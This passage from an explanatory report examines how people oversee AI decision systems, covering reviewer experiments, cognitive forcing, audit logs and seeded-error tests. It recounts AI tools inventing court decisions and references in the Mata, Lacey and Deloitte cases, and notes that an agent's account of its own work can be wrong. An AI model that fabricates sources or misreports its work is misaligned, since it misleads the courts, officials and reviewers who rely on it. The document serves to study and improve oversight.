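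In the experiment, the AI's good record also quickly led people to check less. Between the first and last rounds, the share of questions for which people went straight to the AI and never watched the relevant part rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for longer ones. Møller and colleagues stress that their findings apply to a tool that turns bad after earning trust, not to deceptive assistants in general. Roughly the same thing happens when an update breaks an office system that has worked well for months.

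### Doctors and a failing system

Experts also miss errors when the AI is wrong, as students and online volunteers do, although experience helps a good deal. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

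Those errors were scattered among good suggestions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a whole system breaks down. Their trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

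Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the system was 96 per cent accurate, but they had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right 90 per cent of the time in the first block of ten sounds, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

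The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so participants still caught more than half of its mistakes there. Twenty-four of the participants also classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first judgements did not decline significantly. The fall therefore came mainly from the bad advice, not from harder sounds or the mismatched pictures.

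Most participants did not notice that the system was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said unprompted that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed this. Participants' average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

This is surprising, because by the end there should have been strong signs that the system was failing. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80 per cent of the sounds, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. When the system is right 90 per cent of the time, she will disagree with it on about 26 per cent of sounds, mostly because she is wrong. At 60 per cent reliability she will disagree on 44 per cent, which she could easily attribute to a run of difficult cases. At zero she will disagree on 80 per cent. But she gets no feedback, so she can't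 tell whether she or the system is wrong, and she has read that the system is 96 per cent accurate.

Many participants seem to have blamed themselves. Those who judged each sound first became less confident in their first judgements over the four blocks, although these stayed about as accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

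Judging first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept an AI answer. The researchers had predicted that it would help people overrule bad advice, but it brought no overall improvement. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the recommendation before hearing the sound. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but with 24 people in each and large differences between individuals, the gap in the last block could easily be smaller than it looks, or even due to chance. The trial gives no support for judging first in this task, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

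The study had other limitations. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part. A real system would rarely decline to zero within 40 cases. The doctors had no patient in front of them and little other medical information. In a clinic they might have noticed that the patient was short of breath, but they would also have been busier.

This trial suggests that front-line reviewers are particularly bad at noticing that a system has broken down, which is a different job from catching individual mistakes. Each reviewer sees only a few cases. A hospital that recorded disagreements with the system across all its doctors could see the rate jump from 26 to 44 per cent, even if no single doctor noticed.

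### Invented sources that several people passed on

Adding reviewers doesn't help if each assumes someone else has checked. Three cases from law and consulting show how this happens.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York over an injury on a flight, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document that cited them. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's ruling of June 2023, LoDuca had not read any of the cited cases. He saw a normal-looking legal argument by a colleague he had worked with for many years. The airline's lawyers discovered the problem because they tried to look up the decisions and couldn't find them. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

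In a later case, the California insurance dispute *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief. Lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, received the outline and worked its contents into the brief without knowing that AI had been involved. Michael Wilner, the former judge overseeing this part of the case, found in May 2025 that nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions did not exist. When Wilner queried two citations, the lawyers sent a new version without them but left other errors in. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

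The lawyers at K&L Gates had the authority, skill and tools to check the cases, and one search for each would have been enough. But the outline came from another respectable firm, which gave them reason to think someone had already checked it. Wilner nearly passed on the invented cases too. He wrote that the brief had initially persuaded him, and that he found out the cases didn't exist only when he looked them up to learn more.

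The third case is a review by the consultancy Deloitte, which Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published in July 2025. The review, which cost about A$440,000, examined the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. In October, the Associated Press reported that the review had cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff could have checked the references before delivering the review, and the department's officials could have checked them before publishing it. The review was long and looked professional, and its references named real academics.

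Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. The report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI system and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Even if the recommendations were sound, readers could no longer use the original references to judge them.

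In all three cases, the errors came out when somebody looked up a source or already knew the field well enough to doubt what they read. The people who passed the errors on had mostly judged the document by its appearance and its sender. These errors were relatively easy to catch, because a search for an invented decision finds nothing. When an AI system misdescribes a real decision, the search succeeds, and the reviewer has to read the decision to find the mistake. These cases are also a biased sample, because they became known only after somebody caught the mistake.

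### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This shortfall was concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

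These experiments mostly used AI systems that are now several years old, so the average is weak evidence about any current product. The last result may matter more today, because AI systems now outperform people on more tasks. That result occurs because a person who is less accurate than the system can improve on it only by overruling it at the right moments, and people choose those moments poorly.

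Later experiments broadly fit this explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of giving people advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. The way people received the advice changed how often they followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. If a new design made people follow a system like this 10 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, they would gain 7.5 right answers per hundred and lose 2.5. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see a 5-point rise and conclude that its reviewers had improved, even though they were letting more of the AI's mistakes through.

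In the heart-sound trial, human review lowered accuracy when the AI was usually right and raised it when the AI was often wrong. In the first block, the AI alone would have misclassified 10 sounds in every hundred, but the participants misclassified about 19, so they must have rejected between a tenth and a fifth of its correct answers. When the AI was right half the time or less, they did better than it would have done alone, but worse than they could have done without it. Schlicker and colleagues therefore propose that oversight could count as successful either if the person and the AI together beat the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone. In the last three blocks, the participants met the first standard but not the second.

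The appropriate standard depends on what would happen without the reviewer. Catching 58 per cent of a broken system's mistakes is a benefit if the agency would otherwise let the software decide by itself, but it is a reason to switch the software off if the agency's staff would otherwise do the work unaided.

How suspicious reviewers should be also depends on what happens when they reject an answer. In these experiments, rejecting a right answer usually produced a wrong one, because participants had to choose immediately. In an office, a rejection can send the case back for a second look. If the specialists who screened the Home Office's asylum summaries removed a few good ones by mistake, the caseworkers could still read the transcripts. Reviewers can reasonably be more suspicious when a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve but a missed error would leave someone without her income.

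## What keeps a person effectively in the loop?

The experiments give little reason to think that telling reviewers to be careful will help much. An organisation can instead make each check take less time and effort, arrange the work so that reviewers keep paying attention, give them information that the AI system did not choose, and reward them for finding errors. Each remedy solves a different problem. A caseworker with plenty of time still won't find a doctor's letter that her screen doesn't show, and one who has the letter may not read it if her manager counts only finished cases.

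### Making checks cheaper

People check more when checking is easy, as the cost-benefit rule predicts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies the same reasoning to explanations, in five studies with 731 participants. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out alone. An explanation that points to one line in an employer's letter may make checking that easy. A page of argument for a refusal probably won't, and it gives the reader reasons to agree.

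Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared an AI explanation with two other aids for judging AI-generated answers. They asked 162 members of the US public to judge 15 answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals. The questions covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had a model write plausible falsehoods for about 30 per cent of the answers. One group could read the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation and no article.

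| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the rows above if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers caught is then 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6. For the full article, this is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.74.

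The passages cut the time taken by 28 per cent, and accuracy stayed close to that of the full article. Explanations saved more time, but people who read them missed about 60 per cent of the wrong answers. The overall accuracy figures barely show this, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. If only 2 per cent of answers were wrong, and people were as likely as before to catch a wrong answer or reject a right one, the group with explanations would judge about 97 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the full article and 84 per cent for the passages, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would choose the explanations.

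Irons and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between acquiring information and deciding. The passages reduced the searching readers had to do but left the judgement to them, whereas the explanations also recommended a verdict. People did not trust the explanations more than the article or the passages. But those given explanations had more trust in the AI system that had written the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the article.

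The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was true or false. It sometimes argued against false answers anyway. A model that gave arguments for and against each answer might mislead people less, and Irons and colleagues cite research suggesting that this reduces overreliance without eliminating it.

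People who used passages also rejected about 16 per cent of the right answers. If they checked 10,000 answers with a 2 per cent error rate, they would reject more than 1,500 right answers to catch about 160 errors. On more complex answers, such as a list of threats to an animal, people did best with the full article, though its lead over the passages could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professionals might behave differently.

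The larger problem for a caseworker is that the software chose passages by searching the article for words in the answer. If a summary says that a claimant resigned while there was still work for her, such a search will return the resignation letter and the employer's statement but not the doctor's letter.

### Holding the reviewer's attention

Easy checks don't help someone who has stopped thinking about the drafts. Cognitive forcing is meant to solve that problem. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) tested three forcing designs meant to make people engage with the AI's explanations. The 199 participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Forcing significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with just showing them the explanations.

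Forcing also had drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out that people also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, and did not do significantly better than people without AI. Forcing helped most with participants who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, so it may help least with the reviewers an office worries about most. People also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating.

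Later results are mixed. In an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, reported in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. The designs were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. In the heart-sound trial, judging first brought no overall improvement.

The wording of a prompt also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, for which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether the draft was ready, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A fourth group went straight to the draft.

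Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining it with what-if questions seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, though, so a company that chose between the prompts by surveying its staff would probably pick the less effective one.

The record may be uneven partly because forcing someone to think helps only if she has the information she needs to judge the case. Suppose the caseworker must record her own decision before she sees the tool's recommendation, but has read only the tool's summary. She will write "refuse", see that the tool recommends the same, and feel more certain than before. Deciding first would be a much better safeguard if she had read the file.

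Forcing also takes time. A 30-second pause on each of 500 items would take 250 minutes of a 480-minute day, while pausing on 50 selected items would take 25. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose using friction selectively. Developers would define which actions an agent may take without approval, and group related actions so that the user reviews a finished piece of work. At high-stakes moments, the system would show the user questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

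Their other proposals are for employers. Reviewers would take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Several people would share long or high-stakes reviews in shifts. Reviewers would also regularly do the underlying work without AI to preserve their skills. For example, a caseworker might decide some claims from the full file each month. Reviewers would also learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.

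Most of these ideas come from older research on vigilance, automation and medicine, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of them on people who oversee AI agents. The ideas are also untested as a set. The paper doesn't specify how long a session should last, or how many unaided cases it takes to keep a skill. Mitchell and colleagues say two of the proposals are their own. One is to track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is to compare an agent's style with its users' fatigue. Breaks and practice are easy enough to try without much proof, but an employer should measure whether reviewers catch more errors afterwards.

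### Evidence the AI did not select

None of this would reveal the doctor's letter, or the company register that failed to load. For those, the reviewer needs information from outside the system's selection. An organisation could arrange this in four steps:

1. Record what the system retrieved and what it excluded.
2. Take a random sample of answers and trace each claim to its source.
3. Run a second search that does not use the same system.
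4. Give the person who approves the decision some evidence that the AI did not select.

The record should list every search, every document the system opened, every page that failed to load and every document the answer does not cite. The software that fetches the documents should write it, because a language model's account of its own work can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest giving the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it reports the failure. The purchasing officer's employer could block access to the company register for an afternoon and read what the agent reports.

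A log can include only what the system came across. If a newspaper article about a supplier's new owner never appeared in the system's search results, the log won't mention the article.

Tracing claims shows whether the answers are faithful to the sources they cite. At the speeds Guan measured, tracing 100 answers with ten claims each would take about eight and a half hours with citations to whole documents, and about two and a half hours with citations to exact passages. If nobody finds an unfaithful answer among 100 chosen at random, the true rate of unfaithful answers is probably below 3 per cent, provided the people tracing them don't overlook any.

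The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and does nothing for people whose cases are not in the sample. It recommends samples that represent different groups, closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system reports low confidence, and a way to fix the problems that reviewers find. An organisation should still choose part of the sample at random, because reviewing only low-confidence cases would miss the mistakes that the system makes with high confidence.

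The second search is meant to find what the first one missed, so it shouldn't reuse the AI's search terms or rely on the same index of pages. Huang and colleagues found that Google AI Overviews and ordinary Google searches draw on many of the same websites, which makes an ordinary Google search a poor check on an Overview. For the supplier, the best second search would go directly to the company register. A second search takes too long to do for every answer, so an organisation might reserve it for the random sample and for decisions that are hard to reverse.

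The approver may not need much evidence. The caseworker's screen could list the eight documents that the summary doesn't cite, and a title such as "letter from GP" might prompt her to open one. If the titles are uninformative, the software could open two of the eight at random, giving her a one-in-four chance of seeing the letter. Another option is to ask the claimant which documents matter most and have the caseworker read those in full before the summary. The claimant knows why she left her job, but she may not know which facts count under the rules, and some claimants would list every document.

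The procedure as a whole is untested, and it could easily become a formality, because hurried reviewers won't read long logs. Busy reviewers are most likely to keep using the list of uncited documents, because it is short and appears when they make the decision.

### Giving people a reason to find errors

A reviewer with good evidence and enough energy may still have no incentive to use them. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people overruled more wrong answers when they received rewards and immediate feedback. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward output volume, rewarding careful review, and choosing reviewers who know the subject. They also recommend separating the roles that agents have merged, so that nobody approves an output they benefit from.

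People with the motive and expertise to oversee a system achieve little without the power to change how it is used. In 2020, Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after comparing them with each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group that could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review but faced demands for non-disclosure agreements.

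Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS describes, would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or self-interested, an approach he calls *institutionalised distrust*. Auditors would serve limited terms, several people would share important decisions, the organisation would publish tests of how well its oversight works, and people could challenge the results in court. The EDPS adds that, according to one study, the approach may fail in organisations with biased norms, which is a serious weakness because those organisations need it most.

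Rewards can also distort the work. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If managers reward overrides, reviewers will override sound drafts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could discipline staff using data meant to detect fatigue. A reviewer who expects punishment for every missed error has good reason to reject any doubtful draft, including many that are right.

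### Measuring oversight

Many organisations can easily count how often reviewers override the system. But as with the audit of VioGén, a low override rate could result from either an accurate system or inattentive reviewers. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 drafts a month and neither rejects any correct ones.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 100% | 20% |
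| Drafts overridden | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Wrong drafts that take effect | 0 | 800 |

Changes over time are ambiguous too. If overrides fall from 4 to 2 per cent, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have grown tired. Review times are also hard to interpret, because an experienced reviewer can be both quick and right. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for combinations, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviews that don't get longer when the work becomes more complex. These are useful warning signs, but they don't measure how many errors get through.

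A *seeded-error test* measures that more directly. The organisation places known mistakes among the real drafts and counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose they find 42 out of 60, or 70 per cent. With only 60 mistakes, that estimate is imprecise. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60), or about 58 to 82 per cent.

If the office handles 10,000 items a month and 2 per cent are wrong, it has 200 real errors a month. At a catch rate of 70 per cent, reviewers catch 140 and miss about 60. Across the full interval for the catch rate, the number missed could be anywhere from 36 to 84. To narrow the interval to five points on either side, the office would need about 320 seeded errors, which it could spread over several months.

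The figure also depends on the kind of errors planted. Suppose 40 of the 60 were visible errors, such as wrong dates, and reviewers found 38. The other 20 were missing documents, and they found four. The total is still 42, but the reviewers caught 95 per cent of the visible errors and only 20 per cent of the omissions. If 150 of the 200 real errors are omissions, about 122 errors will get through each month, roughly twice the estimate based on the overall average. An office should therefore report a separate figure for each kind of error, and make sure to include omissions among the planted errors, because they take more effort to invent than wrong dates. It should also count how many sound drafts the reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would score 100 per cent.

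Organisations disagree about where to run such tests. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends a "forced error" mode in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs. In its examples, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, or an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The reviewer has to spot the mistake, mark it and supply the right value. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, before release and during training, because a planted error in a live system could lead to a real mistake.

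That caution makes sense, but a test session probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors. They may know they are being tested, and errors are usually more common in a test than in daily work. If caseworkers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as radiologists did with cancers, an office that relied on a test session would seriously underestimate how many errors get through.

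The EDPS describes how airports test X-ray screeners during real work with Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they found or missed the threat, so the test also gives them the feedback that caseworkers lack. An office could similarly mix invented or closed cases into a reviewer's real work. The software would have to stop a planted decision from taking effect, whatever the reviewer clicked, and tell her immediately that it was a test. Where a failure of that safeguard could injure someone, as with insulin, AESIA's restriction is the better choice.

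Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence that any of these is needed, because even a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors misses one in five.

### When to replace the reviewer

A low score in a seeded-error test may mean that reviewers need more time or better evidence, or that nobody could do the job as designed. The EDPS argues that human oversight cannot repair a system that is scientifically unreliable or conflicts with fundamental rights, and that organisations should reject such systems outright. One of its examples is emotion recognition in recruitment. If software scores an applicant as "anxious", the recruiter has no way to check the score, so her sign-off adds no safeguard. For other controversial systems, the EDPS wants public evaluation and approval before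 use.

A limit on use can be narrower than a ban. An agency could let its tool recommend that the state pay a claim, but have caseworkers decide every possible refusal from the original file. The agency would lose much of the time the tool saved on refusals and would make some wrong payments, but people would be much less likely to lose their income because of a missing letter. Limits also protect people better than review does when the harm happens before the review. If a system picks out people for police to stop and search, an officer who later clears them can't undo the search.

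Automated tests suit questions with a definite answer. A program can check whether a quotation appears in the cited document, whether a section of the law exists, and whether the tool opened every file. Such a check would have flagged the invented court decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, and in Anthropic's test an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. These programs are much less useful for deciding whether an omitted letter matters. But if they remove most of the simple errors, reviewers can spend their time on the hard ones. Managers should expect the override rate to change for that reason alone.

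A right of appeal brings in the claimant, who knows about her back injury and cares more about the result than any reviewer does. The EDPS recommends clear appeal mechanisms and easy ways to report mistakes, partly because the people affected can point out faults that developers and auditors don't see. An office would also learn from successful appeals which errors its reviewers missed, and could count them instead of relying on an estimate.

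But an appeal comes after the refusal, and many people never make one. If 60 wrongful refusals pass review in a month, and a quarter of the claimants appeal and four out of five of those win, the office corrects 12 refusals and leaves 48 in place. Appeals also don't catch wrongful approvals, because claimants don't contest mistakes in their own favour. A claimant also needs to know the reasons for a refusal, and ideally to see the summary behind it, or she may not realise that her letter was missing.

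An appeal is a separate safeguard only if the person who hears it doesn't depend on the same selection of evidence. In Nevada, the referee's hearing is already the appeal. The claimant can mention the letter there, which is an advantage over a decision on paper. But if the tool leaves the letter out of the draft ruling and the referee signs the draft, the district court that hears any further challenge cannot substitute its judgement for hers.
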